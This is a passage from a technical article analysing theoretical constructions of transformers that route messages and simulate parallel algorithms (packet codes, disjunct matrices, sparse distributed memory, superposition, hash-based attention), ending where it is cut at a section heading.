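The encoder needs access to A. For s = 2 and N = 1,000, storing the whole matrix takes about 330 megabytes. For a million positions, the matrix has 10¹² rows and takes about 660 terabytes, even though the head sends vectors with only 21,224 coordinates. The proof lets each position have its own functions, so each position would have to store only the rows for its own messages, but those rows still take about 660 megabytes. An ordinary transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its shared feed-forward network would have to contain the whole table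 or compute the entries from a formula, which the random-matrix proof does not provide.

The decoder is simpler, at least for small s. With s = 2, the only possible marks are 0, ½ and 1, so the network can find the number of senders by checking whether any mark equals ½. It must then gather the clean packets from thousands of slots, remove duplicates and arrange the messages in a form the next layer can use. The lemma treats all of this as one step and does not count the computation it requires.

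Liu and colleagues argue that they can assume arbitrary functions because the model of parallel computing they want to match makes the same assumption about its machines. They add that the machines in many concrete algorithms do only simple calculations, which a small network could carry out. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations between deliveries, but it does not cover encoding and decoding packets, which the machines in that model never have to do.

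In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) construct a transformer whose weights do not grow with the input. It applies the same layers repeatedly and has extra attention heads that interact directly with a graph. It can run several standard algorithms, including Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and its number of parameters does not depend on the graph's size. Finite precision still limits how large a graph it can handle.

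The packet lemma also assumes that attention has no mask. In the six-slot example, position 3 sends a message back to position 2, which the mask in most language models would block. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* points out that a masked transformer can simulate an unmasked one with the same number of layers if the designer appends blank tokens to the text. The number of blank tokens is proportional to the text's length times the number of layers.

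## Which errors the redundancy corrects

The packet scheme sends many copies of every message. Engineers often use this kind of redundancy to protect data against damage, but it helps only if the receiver can distinguish good copies from bad ones, which depends on the kind of error.

Four kinds of error matter here. Messages can collide in a slot. Rounding or interference from other information can add a little noise to every coordinate. A single coordinate can disappear or take a completely wrong value. A damaged query can make the head read from the wrong positions or give the right ones unequal weights.

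Sanford and colleagues designed the scheme to correct collisions, and it is guaranteed to correct all of them as long as no position sends or receives more than s messages. It is much weaker against the other three kinds of error.

### Noise in the marks

The decoder calculates the number of senders by dividing 1 by the smallest nonzero mark. In the six-slot example, position 2 has a blank slot with a mark of 0. If noise raises that mark to 0.01, the decoder calculates that there are 100 senders, treats the blank slot as the only clean one and discards both real messages. Noise smaller than this would have the same effect.

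In the proof, rounding removes the noise that softmax creates, but it would not remove noise from other parts of a network that write to the same coordinates.

A decoder can tolerate more noise if it uses the fact that only a few marks are possible. With at most s senders, the smallest nonzero mark must be 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/s. The two closest values, 1/s and 1/(s − 1), differ by 1/(s(s − 1)), so rounding to the nearest value works if the noise is less than half of that. The limit is 0.25 for s = 2 but only 0.0056 for s = 10. The messages can tolerate more noise than the marks. With ten senders, a whole number can still be recovered after an error of up to 0.05 in its coordinate.

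Larger noise can make a corrupted slot look clean. Suppose positions 1 and 3 both send a message to position 6. Position 1 also sends the number 4 to position 5, position 3 also sends the number 2 to position 1, and these extra messages collide in a slot. With entries ordered as message, sender, recipient and mark, position 6 receives the average of (4, 1, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 1, 1), which is (3, 2, 3, 1). If noise lowers the mark from 1 to 0.7, it rounds to ½, the value for a clean slot. Doubling the other entries then gives the message 6 from position 4, addressed to position 6. Position 6 accepts it even though position 4 sent nothing.

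The destination field catches most errors of this kind, because the addresses of two colliding packets rarely add up to the receiver's own address. Requiring several copies to agree would catch more, but each message would then need several private slots, meaning slots that no other message reaching the same receiver uses. The proof guarantees only one private slot per message, but with 2,653 slots for 1,000 positions and s = 2, a random matrix almost certainly gives every message at least 100, whichever three other messages arrive with it.

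### Lost or altered coordinates

In the six-slot example, slot 3 holds the only clean copy of the message 9. If slot 3's mark drops to zero, the message is lost. If its first coordinate changes from 4.5 to 5, position 2 reads the message as 10, even though the packet's address and mark are still valid. The mark only counts the senders, so it can't be used to check the message.

Adding copies does not solve this unless the decoder also changes. One altered mark in a blank slot still gives the wrong number of senders, no matter how many clean copies there are. The original decoder also outputs both values if two clean copies differ.

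With 100 private slots per message, a designer could fix both problems by taking the smallest nonzero mark that at least 50 slots share and accepting only packets that appear in at least 50 slots. Up to 49 altered slots would then cause no errors, because every real packet would still have at least 51 copies and a false one at most 49.

The decoder would have to use the marks to discard corrupted copies before taking a majority vote, because collisions can corrupt most of them. With s = 3, up to nine messages can meet at a receiver, and one in ten entries of the random matrix is a 1. When nine messages meet, each copy arrives clean with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

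### A damaged query

Sending more copies does not help when a damaged query makes the head miss a sender, because all of that sender's copies travel in the same vector and are lost together. Reading from an extra sender does less harm, because the receiver discards packets addressed to other positions, but the extra packets can cause more collisions than the matrix allows for.

Even slight damage can make a receiver discard its packets, because the decoder assumes that all senders have equal weight. Suppose a damaged query gives position 1 a score that is 0.01 higher than position 3's. In a text of 1,000 positions, the scores need a scaling factor of about 55, so the two weights, and the marks in the clean slots of the six-slot example, become 0.634 and 0.366 instead of ½. If the decoder rounds both marks to ½ and doubles the packets, their destinations become 2.54 and 1.46. These round to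 3 and 1, so position 2 discards both packets.

Dividing each slot by its own mark would recover both packets. But with three senders, unequal weights can also hide a collision. If the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, a slot where the second and third senders collide has a mark of ½, the same as a slot with only the first sender's packet.

### Disjunct matrices

The slot matrix is a superimposed code, a kind of matrix that Kautz and Singleton described in 1964. Each item has a binary codeword, and the bitwise OR of the codewords present is enough to identify their items, if there are not too many.

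The term "disjunct matrix" comes from group testing, which screens many people by pooling their blood samples. Each row of the matrix is a person, each column is a pooled test, and a 1 means the person's blood goes into that pool. Suppose at most b − 1 people are infected. A healthy person and all the infected people together make up at most b rows, so at least one pool contains the healthy person's blood and no infected blood. That test comes back negative, which shows that the person is healthy.

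D'yachkov and Rykov proved in 1982 that the number of columns must be at least proportional to b² log n / log b, provided the number of rows, n, is large compared with b². The random matrix needs about b² log n columns. For routing, b = s² and n = N², so the lower bound becomes s⁴ log N / log s. A better matrix with the same property could therefore reduce the number of columns by at most a factor of about log s.

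This limit applies to the matrix, not to the routing task. The factor of s⁴ arises because every message has its own row, so s² separate messages can collide at a receiver. A sender could instead pack all its messages into one bundle, each labeled with its destination, and copy the bundle into slots that depend only on the sender. At most s bundles then meet at a receiver, so b = s and 12s² ln N slots are enough. Each slot must be about s times as large, so for messages of fixed length the total width grows as s³ log N instead of s⁴ log N. Liu and colleagues' version also allows s³, but it uses one head per message, while the bundles need only one head in total.

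For s = 2, a designer can build the matrix for bundles simply by giving each position a different set of six slots out of 13. There are 1,716 such sets, enough for 1,000 positions. No set of six contains another, so when two bundles meet, each has at least one slot to itself. If each message is one number, a bundle takes six coordinates: two messages, two destinations, the source and the mark. The values therefore need only 78 coordinates, compared with 10,612 in the original construction.

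### Minimum distance

Ordinary error-correcting codes protect against altered symbols rather than collisions. The minimum distance of a code is the smallest number of places in which two of its codewords differ. If the minimum distance is 2e + 1, a codeword with up to e wrong symbols is still closer to the original than to any other codeword, so a decoder can correct it. The simplest example is to repeat a bit three times and decode by majority vote. The codewords 000 and 111 differ in three places, so the vote can correct one error.

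A large minimum distance does not prevent collisions. The codewords 11110000, 00001111 and 11001100 all differ in at least four places, so a decoder can correct one flipped bit. But the first two codewords together have a 1 in every place, so the third has no private place. Conversely, the codewords 100, 010 and 001 each have a private place, but losing a single 1 erases a codeword.

A code can protect against both kinds of error if every codeword has many 1s and any two codewords share only a few of them. Kautz and Singleton used this idea to construct disjunct matrices from polynomials. With their construction, a position can also calculate its slots from a formula, so encoding doesn't require storing a huge random table.

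For 1,000 positions and s = 2, there are a million pairs of source and destination. If we number the pairs and write each number in base 17, it has five digits, a₀ to a₄. These digits define the polynomial

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ (mod 17),

where "mod 17" means the remainder after division by 17. We then divide the slots into 13 groups of 17, one group for each x from 0 to 12, and put a copy of the message into slot f(x) of each group. Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most four values of x. Three other messages can therefore spoil at most 12 of the 13 copies, which leaves at least one clean.

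This takes 221 slots, compared with 2,653 in the original formula. Using all 17 values of x would take 289 slots and leave every message at least five private slots, so a majority vote among them would still be correct if two were altered.

The table compares how many coordinates the value vectors have when s = 2 and each message is one number. For a million positions, the polynomial construction uses base 29 with 25 groups of slots, and the bundles use 23 slots.

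| Construction | 1,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrix, by the formula | 10,612 | 21,224 |
| Polynomials | 884 | 2,900 |
| One bundle per sender | 78 | 138 |

### Bloom filters

Burton Bloom proposed another related structure in 1970, which saves space by accepting a small risk of error. A Bloom filter records which items belong to a set, using an array of m bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program computes k hashes of it, each of which gives a place in the array, and sets the bits at those places to 1. To test whether an item is in the set, it checks the same k places. If any of them holds a 0, the item is definitely absent. If all of them hold a 1, the item is probably present, but other items may have set those bits. After n items, the probability of such a false positive is about

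(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ.

With 1,000 bits, 100 items and seven hashes, this is about 0.8%. Adding another 100 items raises it to 14%.

A false positive happens when the items present together cover every position of an absent item. A disjunct matrix prevents this for every set of up to b − 1 items, but its width must grow roughly as b². A Bloom filter can keep its error rate constant with a width that grows only in proportion to the number of items, because it does not have to prevent false positives for every possible set.

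A Bloom filter can only test whether an item is present. It doesn't show how many items set a given bit, whereas the validity marks in the packet scheme do. It also has no protection against lost bits. If a single 1 changes to 0, the filter gives the wrong answer for every stored item that uses that bit.

### Sparse distributed memory

All these schemes require the exact address. An ordinary hash usually sends an address with one wrong digit to a completely different set of places. Sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva developed in 1988 as a model of memory in the brain, instead stores items with similar addresses in overlapping sets of places.

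The memory has many storage locations, each with a fixed random address of n bits. Each item has an n-bit address and content to store. Writing an item adds its content to every location whose address differs from the item's in at most d bits. Reading averages the contents of all locations within d bits of the query, then rounds each entry of the average to 0 or 1. An item counts once for each location within d bits of both its address and the query, so items with addresses close to the query have the most weight.

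As a small example, suppose addresses have ten bits, d is 3 and every one of the 1,024 possible addresses has a location. (A realistic memory would have locations at only a tiny fraction of them.) Each item is then stored in 176 locations.

| Bits that differ between query and item | Locations both reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 176 |
| 1 or 2 | 92 |
| 3 or 4 | 50 |
| 5 or 6 | 20 |
| 7 or more | 0 |

A query with two wrong bits still reaches 92 copies of the right item. If the memory also holds four items that each differ from the query in six bits, they contribute 80 copies in total, so the right item still has the majority on every bit. Five such items would contribute 100 copies and could produce an error at any bit where all five have the wrong value.

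Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, show that this way of reading is close to softmax attention. Their derivation starts from the number of locations that the query and an item both reach. They count these exactly with binomial coefficients, then use the normal distribution to show that the number falls roughly exponentially with the number of differing bits, v:

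shared locations ≈ c₁ e^(−c₂v).

In the table, the number roughly halves with every two extra bits, which gives a c₂ of about 0.32.

The next step is to replace bit differences with inner products. If we write two n-bit addresses with +1 and −1 as the digits and scale them to unit length, their inner product is 1 − 2v/n. Rearranging this gives v = (n/2)(1 − q · k), where q is the query and k is the item's address. Substituting it into the exponential gives a weight proportional to

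e^(β q·k), with β = c₂n/2.

In the example, β is about 1.6. Dividing each weight by the total gives the softmax formula, with the items' addresses as keys and their contents as values.

The approximation requires queries and keys of unit length, which standard attention does not enforce, although Bricken and Pehlevan argue that layer normalisation has a similar effect. It also requires a β that suits the radius d. The exponential fits well only for items close to the query, because the true overlap is zero for items more than 2d bits away, while softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. This makes little difference if the distant items have tiny weights. Bricken and Pehlevan also assume that the items' addresses are random when they calculate the best radius.

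The best radius depends on what the memory is for. In calculations with 64-bit addresses, up to 1,024 items and a location at every address, a radius of 5 stores the most items, 11 gives the best chance of retrieving the right item with an undamaged query, and 15 tolerates the most damage to the query. A larger radius means a smaller β and therefore softer attention.

Bricken and Pehlevan report that pretrained GPT-2 models satisfy the conditions. Their most direct test used a transformer variant that normalises queries and keys, with the original GPT-2 models as further support. This is evidence that the two reading formulas are similar at the values of β that models learn.

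Kanerva's memory keeps many copies of each item, so losing a few locations barely matters. An attention head keeps only one key and one value per position, so it has no backup if that value is lost. Softmax attention can therefore tolerate damaged queries, as Kanerva's memory does, without tolerating damaged storage. Tolerating damaged queries also makes items with similar addresses interfere with each other, even when the query is exact.

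### Suppressing errors between layers

Data in a deep network has to stay usable through many layers, each of which can add errors. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They construct feed-forward networks, without attention, that compute with more true/false features than they have neurons.

The basic layer checks every pair of features at once to see whether both are present. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so its output is positive only if at least two of its features are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons that include both. If a third feature, C, is also present, the neurons that also include C output 2 instead of 1, but if only one in ten of the averaged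 neurons includes C, the average is 1.1.

Averaging reduces the error without eliminating it, and the remaining errors could grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correction layers. An error-correction layer returns the same features with less interference, provided a vector with w coordinates stores no more than about w^1.5 features and the interference is at most about 1/√w. A network of width w can then simulate a logical circuit with about w^1.5 values per layer, even if the circuit is very deep. This works for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, provided only a few features are present at a time.

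*Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how to pack many small networks, called circuits, into a larger one. Each of the T circuits has d neurons per layer, and the large network has D. Only z of the circuits are active on a given input. Each circuit neuron is spread over S neurons of the large network, and its value is read back as their average.

In this construction, each circuit neuron has a group of S neurons, and any two groups share at most one neuron. The groups therefore form a disjunct matrix, since S − 1 other active circuits cannot cover all S neurons of a group. But the network averages all S neurons, whereas the packet decoder picks out only those free of collisions. Every active circuit that shares a neuron with another circuit therefore adds 1/S of its signal to the other circuit's average as an error.

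Without suppression, the errors would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total (Td) than the large network (D), which is the only case where superposition is needed. An earlier post in the series calculated these errors incorrectly, so its construction fails over many layers.

The corrected construction requires inactive circuits to output exactly zero even when their input is slightly noisy. Neurons that belong only to inactive circuits then stay at zero, and noise can pass only through the small share of neurons that active circuits use. Error still accumulates in active circuits, reaching about √((l − 1)zT) × d/D at layer l. To keep even the worst errors below the signal, the number of circuits T can be at most about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors. A layer can store exponentially many features in superposition,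 but the number of circuits that can compute with them grows only as the square of the width.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests this construction with weights set by hand. The large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and contains 557 circuits of width 4, so there are 2.2 circuit neurons for every real neuron. Each circuit neuron is spread over six real neurons. A circuit holds a two-number vector and an indicator that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. At each layer, an active circuit rotates its vector by a fixed angle.

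The indicator α passes through a step function at every layer:

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. (One formula in the post has the two terms in the opposite order, but the weights it lists are correct.) Any value up to 0.25 becomes exactly 0, and any value from 0.75 upwards becomes exactly 1. Using ReLU(2α − 1) instead would save a neuron, but it doubles errors in active circuits. An indicator of 0.9 would become 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.2 and then 0.

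If an inactive circuit shares a neuron with one active circuit, its indicator is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the step function removes the error. If it shares neurons with two active circuits, the indicator is 0.33 and the step function returns 0.17, so part of the error remains.

Rounding cannot correct errors in the rotating vector, because the vector can take any value. Errors in the vectors of active circuits therefore accumulate from layer to layer. The packet decoder does not accumulate errors this way because its messages are whole numbers, which it can restore exactly after each delivery.

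In the experiment, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. All 557 circuits beat this baseline for two rotations with one active circuit, but for only one rotation with two active circuits. With three active circuits, at least one circuit failed to beat it on the first rotation.

The post's error formulas were mostly accurate while the errors were small. Once the noise was large enough to pass through the step function, it switched on neurons that should have been inactive, which let through more noise and switched on still more neurons. The post calls this a "seizure". It began in the indicators of inactive circuits and spread to the rest of the network.

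Spreading each value over more neurons would reduce the error from each collision, but there are not enough neurons to do this indefinitely. The 1,000 neurons form four sets of 250, one for each of a circuit's four neurons. No two circuits may share a pair of neurons, so a simple count of the available pairs gives

T ≤ 250 × 249 / (S(S − 1)).

For 557 circuits, this allows an S of at most 11. The post uses 6 because its method for choosing the groups doesn't have enough suitable spacings for a larger S. A commenter suggested giving a larger share of the neurons to the indicators, and an author replied that this might be a better division but that the extra copies would not make the noise more independent. Storing the indicators once at the start and copying them from layer to layer would also prevent the seizures in this task, but would not work if later circuits depended on the results of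 earlier ones.

The same author says the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At a width of 1,000, this allows 250 circuits with 1,000 neurons in total, so each circuit neuron could have had its own real neuron. If the same limit holds for larger networks, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could run 25,000 such circuits, or ten circuit neurons for every real one.

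## Running parallel algorithms with routed messages

The packet decoder restores whole-number messages exactly, so a transformer can compute with them and send the results onward in the next layer. Computers in a cluster similarly alternate between computing separately and exchanging messages. Sanford and colleagues use this similarity to turn algorithms for clusters into transformers.

### Massively Parallel Computation

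Theorists study such clusters with a model called Massively Parallel Computation (MPC), which dates from 2010. An input of n words (whole numbers of about log n bits) is split among many machines, each with memory for s words. In each round, every machine computes any function of its memory and sends up to s words to machines of its choice. The algorithm, or protocol, must ensure that no machine receives more than s words. Theorists don't count computation within a machine, so they judge an algorithm mainly by how many rounds it takes.

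Suppose 10,000 machines with room for 100 words each have to add up a million numbers. Each machine adds its own 100 numbers and sends the total to one of 100 collecting machines. Each collector adds the 100 totals it receives and sends the result to a single machine, which adds those results to get the answer. This takes two rounds. If each machine had room for only ten words, it would take five. In general, adding n numbers on machines with s = n^δ words of memory takes about 1/δ − 1 rounds, however large n is.

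### One round per layer

Each position in the transformer simulates one machine, and its vector stores that machine's memory. The functions that produce the query, key and value also perform the machine's local computation. The packet scheme delivers the messages, and the decoder's output is the machine's memory at the start of the next round.

Theorem 3.1 of Sanford and colleagues states the result for machines with s = O(n^δ) words of memory. For every deterministic protocol with R rounds, there is a transformer with n positions that computes the same output and has

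- R + 1 layers,
- width O(n^(4δ) log n), and
- O(log log n) heads per layer.

The transformer has R + 1 layers because the input and output need rearranging. It starts with one word at each position, so the first layer gathers the input into groups of s words. The last layer spreads the answer out again, and the R − 1 layers between them route messages. If the protocol uses more machines than there are tokens, the designer appends blank tokens to the text.

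The packet lemma gives a width of s⁴ log n, so the theorem is useful only for δ below ¼. The constants are also large. For machines with ten words of memory, even the head that carries one-word messages has a width smaller than the text's length only when the text is longer than about 16 million positions.

The heads divide the messages by length, since padding them all to s words for a single head would raise the width to s⁵ log n. A head for lengths from a to 2a³ carries at most s/a messages per machine, so its width is proportional to

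(s/a)⁴ × 2a³ = 2s⁴/a.

The shortest message lengths covered by successive heads are 1, 2, 16 and 8,192, and a fifth head would start at about 1.1 trillion. Four heads therefore cover every practical message length, and their combined width is about 1.6 times that of the first head.

### Finding connected components

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. Two nodes are in the same connected component if a path of edges connects them. The transformer receives the graph as a list of edges, with two tokens for each edge, and must determine which nodes are in the same component.

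A simple method gives every node a number and has each node repeatedly take the smallest number among its neighbours. Information then travels one edge per round, so a path of 1,000 edges takes 1,000 rounds. Shortcuts make this much faster. Suppose each node stores a pointer to the next node on a cycle. In each round, it reads the smallest number so far and the pointer stored at the node it points to, then replaces its own pointer with the one it read. This doubles the distance the pointers cover each round.

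The table follows this method on the cycle 1 → 5 → 3 → 7 → 1.

| Node | Points to | After one doubling | Smallest number so far | Smallest after two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A cycle of 1,024 nodes needs ten doublings, and each takes one round for the questions and one for the answers. General graphs are harder, because a node may have more neighbours than its machine can store, but MPC algorithms for them also finish in a logarithmic number of rounds. Sanford and colleagues apply their theorem to an algorithm by Coy and Czumaj. The resulting transformer finds all connected components in O(log D) layers, where D is the greatest distance between two nodes in the same component. Its width is O(N^ε), where ε can be any positive constant. Similar algorithms give transformers that find spanning forests,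 which connect each component with as few edges as possible.

Graph neural networks, which pass messages only along the edges of the input graph, cannot match this. On some graphs, such a network with width N^0.1 needs roughly N^0.2 layers to decide whether a chosen set of edges connects all the nodes. A transformer avoids this limit because any position can send a message to any other, whether or not an edge joins their nodes.

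Trained models show a difference in the same direction. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* reports that a transformer with 60 million parameters classified graphs as connected or not with 92.9% accuracy after 1,000 training examples and 98.0% after 100,000. The best of three graph neural networks improved only from 94.0% to 94.4%. These scores do not show whether the transformer learned anything like the shortcut algorithm.

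### Why fewer layers are probably not enough

Sanford and colleagues also prove a converse, that MPC can simulate transformers, to show that the logarithmic depth is close to optimal. In the simulation, one machine per token computes that token's query, key and value, and another machine for each pair of tokens computes the score between them.

With a million tokens, each query has to reach a million scoring machines, far more than one machine can contact in a round. The query therefore travels through a tree of intermediate machines. If each machine can pass it on to 100 others, three levels are enough. The results return through the same tree, and each machine combines the partial averages it receives. For example, if one group of tokens has a total softmax weight of 2 and an average value of 10, and another has a weight of 6 and an average of 20, the combined weight is 8 and the combined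 average is 17.5.

One attention layer takes nine rounds in this example. More generally, an L-layer transformer whose width times its number of heads is O(N^δ) takes O(L/(δ′ − δ)) rounds on machines with O(N^δ′) words of memory, where δ′ is any number between δ and 1. The simulation needs about N² machines, or a trillion for a million tokens.

Any lower limit on the number of MPC rounds therefore implies a lower limit on transformer depth. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture proposes that machines whose memory grows more slowly than the input need at least order log N rounds to distinguish a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes, even with N² machines. The doubling method above achieves this number of rounds.

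If the conjecture is true, a transformer that decides connectivity for components of diameter up to D needs at least order log D layers. The result requires D to be at least N^ε and the width times the number of heads to be O(D^(1−ε)), for some positive constant ε. Researchers widely believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that links MPC to Boolean circuits and explains why such limits are hard to prove.

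*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* extends the depth limit to a family of related tasks, including detecting cycles and testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. MPC protocols can convert any of these tasks into any other in a constant number of rounds, so a much shallower transformer for one task would give much shallower transformers for all of them. The paper also proves, without relying on a conjecture, that a single-layer transformer can decide connectivity only if its width times its number of heads grows almost in proportion to N.

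### Reducing the width

The fourth power in Theorem 3.1 excludes many useful algorithms. A protocol with √n words of memory per machine would need vectors with more than n² coordinates. The improved theorem in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* reduces the width for machines with O(N^δ) words of memory to O(N^(δ+ε)), for any positive constant ε. The depth remains proportional to the number of rounds.

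Each machine communicates directly with at most k partners per round, and intermediate machines relay its other messages, so the packets need a width of only k⁴s log N.

Machines can reach each other through a few partners if each step changes only part of the address. Suppose a million machines have six-digit addresses, and machine 123456 has a message for machine 789012. It first sends the message to 783456, changing only the first two digits. The second step takes the message to 789056, and the third to 789012. Each machine has only 99 possible partners in each step, yet three steps connect any two machines. This scheme could overload an intermediate machine if many messages passed through it at once, but the proof of the improved theorem guarantees a protocol that stays within the memory limit.

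Liu and colleagues restate the number of rounds this detour requires. If k = N^ρ, an R-round protocol becomes one with O(R/ρ²) rounds, ignoring a factor that depends on the number of machines. Setting ρ = 0.05 adds 0.2 to the exponent of the width and makes 1/ρ² equal to 400, so each round of the original protocol may take hundreds of layers.

The narrower vectors make the theorem useful for protocols with about √N words of memory. For example, transformers of logarithmic depth and width O(N^(1/2+ε)) can find shortest paths in a graph and compute its diameter. It is an open question whether width N^ε with blank tokens would be enough for these tasks.

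### Attention with hash tables

The two simulations do not match, because simulating a transformer takes about N² machines, while the protocols that transformers simulate typically use about N. Liu and colleagues argue that this gap is probably unavoidable for standard attention. If the local computations are fast, an ordinary computer can carry out one round of a protocol in time nearly proportional to the number of machines. Computing attention over N positions seems to require close to N² steps, so a simulation with far fewer than N² machines would give an unexpectedly fast way to compute attention.

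They therefore replace standard attention with a faster mechanism, approximate nearest neighbour attention (ANNA). ANNA gives weight only to keys reasonably close to the query, which it finds with locality-sensitive hashing. This hashing is more likely to give two vectors the same code when they are close together.

One simple hash of this type records which side of a random plane through the origin a vector lies on. Two vectors 18 degrees apart get the same answer with probability 0.9, and two at right angles with probability 0.5. Combining ten such answers into one code lowers these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.001, so the distant pair rarely shares a code, but the nearby pair often differs too. Using ten separate tables, each with its own random planes, raises the probability of sharing a code in at least one table to 98.6% for the nearby pair and 1% for the distant pair.

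ANNA computes its output as follows:

1. In every table, add each position's value to the bucket for its key's code, and count how many values the bucket contains.
2. For each query, find the matching bucket in every table.
3. Add up the sums and the counts from these buckets, then divide the total sum by the total count.

A key that shares four buckets with the query gets four times as much weight as a key that shares one. This is the counting rule of Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, with buckets in place of storage locations.

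The guarantee uses two distances, r and cr. With high probability, every key within distance r of the query gets some weight, and every key beyond cr gets none. Keys in between may or may not get weight. Apart from logarithmic factors and the vector width, the running time is N^(1+3ρ), where ρ now measures the quality of the hash and can be close to 1/c². For c = 10, the time grows as N^1.03 instead of N², but the uncertain range extends from r to 10r.

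### Exact matches and a closer equivalence

Routing needs only exact-match attention, the special case in which r is zero and c is unlimited, so each query attends only to keys equal to it. The queries and keys are the receivers' addresses. If no key matches, the output is zero, so the construction needs no start token. Sorting the keys and finding each match by binary search takes nearly linear time, without locality-sensitive hashing.

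Liu and colleagues prove that, with the same limit on communication partners, ANNA transformers can simulate any R-round protocol in O(R) layers, using vectors only slightly wider than the machines' memory. The number of heads these transformers need grows as a small power of N, whereas the routing lemma for standard attention needs one head for messages of similar length.

In the other direction, MPC can simulate ANNA with far fewer machines because it no longer needs one for every pair of tokens. The machines sort the keys by their hash codes, add up the values in each bucket and return the totals to the matching queries. If the transformer's width times its number of heads is O(N^ε) and each machine has O(N^ε′) words of memory, with ε′ larger than ε, the number of machines is

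O(N^(1 + ε − ε′ + 3/c²)).

For c = 10 and ε′ − ε = 0.1, the exponent is 0.93, compared with 2 for standard attention, so the equivalence is much closer. Converting in either direction still increases the number of rounds or layers by a constant factor and the memory or width by a small power of N.

The same method shows that ANNA can simulate low-rank attention, another family of fast approximations, with only a constant factor more layers. Low-rank attention summarises all the keys and values in one small matrix and uses that matrix for every query.

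Hashing alone does not guarantee this power. Reformer, an earlier model, sorts positions by their hash codes and lets each position read only from a small chunk of the sorted list. If the chunks were fixed in advance, each position in a three-layer model with chunks of 64 could depend on at most 64³ = 262,144 positions, too few to add a million numbers. Liu and colleagues conclude that any additional power must come from the sorting.

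### Training experiments

A small change to a vector can abruptly move it into a different bucket, which prevents ordinary gradient training. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small models using softmax attention with unit-length queries and keys, then replaced the attention with hash tables.

In the first task, the model received 32 numbers between 1 and 36 and had to determine, for each one, whether another number in the sequence added to it to make 37. In theory, a single exact-match head with one coordinate can do this. A position holding x uses x as its query, 37 − x as its key and 1 as its value, so the output is 1 if a partner exists and 0 otherwise. The trained model had one layer, one head and 64 dimensions. After the replacement, eight hash tables with one hash function each were enough for zero error on 256 test sequences.

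The second task was to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Each sequence had 100 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four symbols, and the model had two layers. With 32 tables in the first layer and four in the second, the error rate was about 20%, compared with 75% for random guessing. Adding more tables to the first layer brought the error rate below 10%.

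These results show that the replacement can at least partly preserve trained attention patterns. They are not evidence of a speed-up at this scale, because the researchers tried up to 96 tables in the first layer, and looking up 96 buckets for each query saves almost nothing when there are only 100 keys to compare. The error rates for the second task are also the lowest across four settings of the number of hash functions.

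### Hashing for speed and hashing for storage

ANNA and the packet scheme both use several hashes per item. In ANNA, a query finds a nearby key when their hashes collide, so extra tables make a match more likely. The packet scheme hashes the sender and receiver to choose where a message goes within the value vector. A collision there destroys a copy of the message, so the scheme places copies in several slots to raise the chance that at least one avoids a collision.

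The packets' redundancy cannot make up for a key that ANNA's tables miss, just as it cannot make up for a sender that a damaged query misses. Even with accurate attention, exact-match routing still needs the packet code to separate messages that arrive in the same average.

Fast attention can work without hashing. *kNN Attention Demystified* (Haris, 2024) analyses methods in which each query reads mainly from the k keys with the highest scores, found with any suitable search index. The attention output is an average weighted by probabilities, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling positions with probability equal to their attention weights and averaging their values.

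Choosing a position this way normally requires all n scores. An equivalent method adds suitable random noise to every score and selects the highest result. A key outside the top k can be selected only if its noise is exceptionally large, which happens for at most n/k of them on average. Setting k to √n makes k and n/k equal. With a million keys, the algorithm examines the 1,000 highest-scoring keys and, on average, at most 1,000 others. If the index is efficient, the total time grows as roughly n^1.5 instead of n².

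Packet routing suits this approach in one respect, because all the senders that matter to a receiver are among its highest-scoring keys as long as there are at most √n of them. But Haris's proven accuracy guarantee for the sampling method assumes that no value is larger than order log n, while packet addresses can be as large as n. To rely on the guarantee, a designer would have to write each address as a series of digits.

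## Testing whether training finds the constructed solution

The transformers described so far that route packets and find connected components exist because a person or a proof specified them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little to reduce errors, so it may never arrive at the same design. Getting from "a transformer can do X this way" to "this trained transformer does X this way" takes four claims:

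1. The mechanism fits in a model of this size.
2. Training can reach it.
3. Training prefers it to other solutions that give the same answers.
4. The trained model's internal computation matches it.

A construction shows only that a transformer can implement the mechanism, and even that holds only if the transformer can meet the construction's unstated resource requirements. Researchers need experiments or proofs about gradient descent to find out whether training can reach the constructed solution. To show that training finds it more often than other solutions, they need repeated training runs and a way to tell the solutions apart. To show that a trained model uses the same mechanism, they need to examine its internal computations and, ideally, change intermediate values to see whether the output changes as expected if the model uses that mechanism.

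Anyone who has found the constructed solution in a particular trained model doesn't need to test the other claims for that model, because training evidently reached that solution and settled on it. The other claims matter for predicting what unexamined models contain.

### The k-hop task

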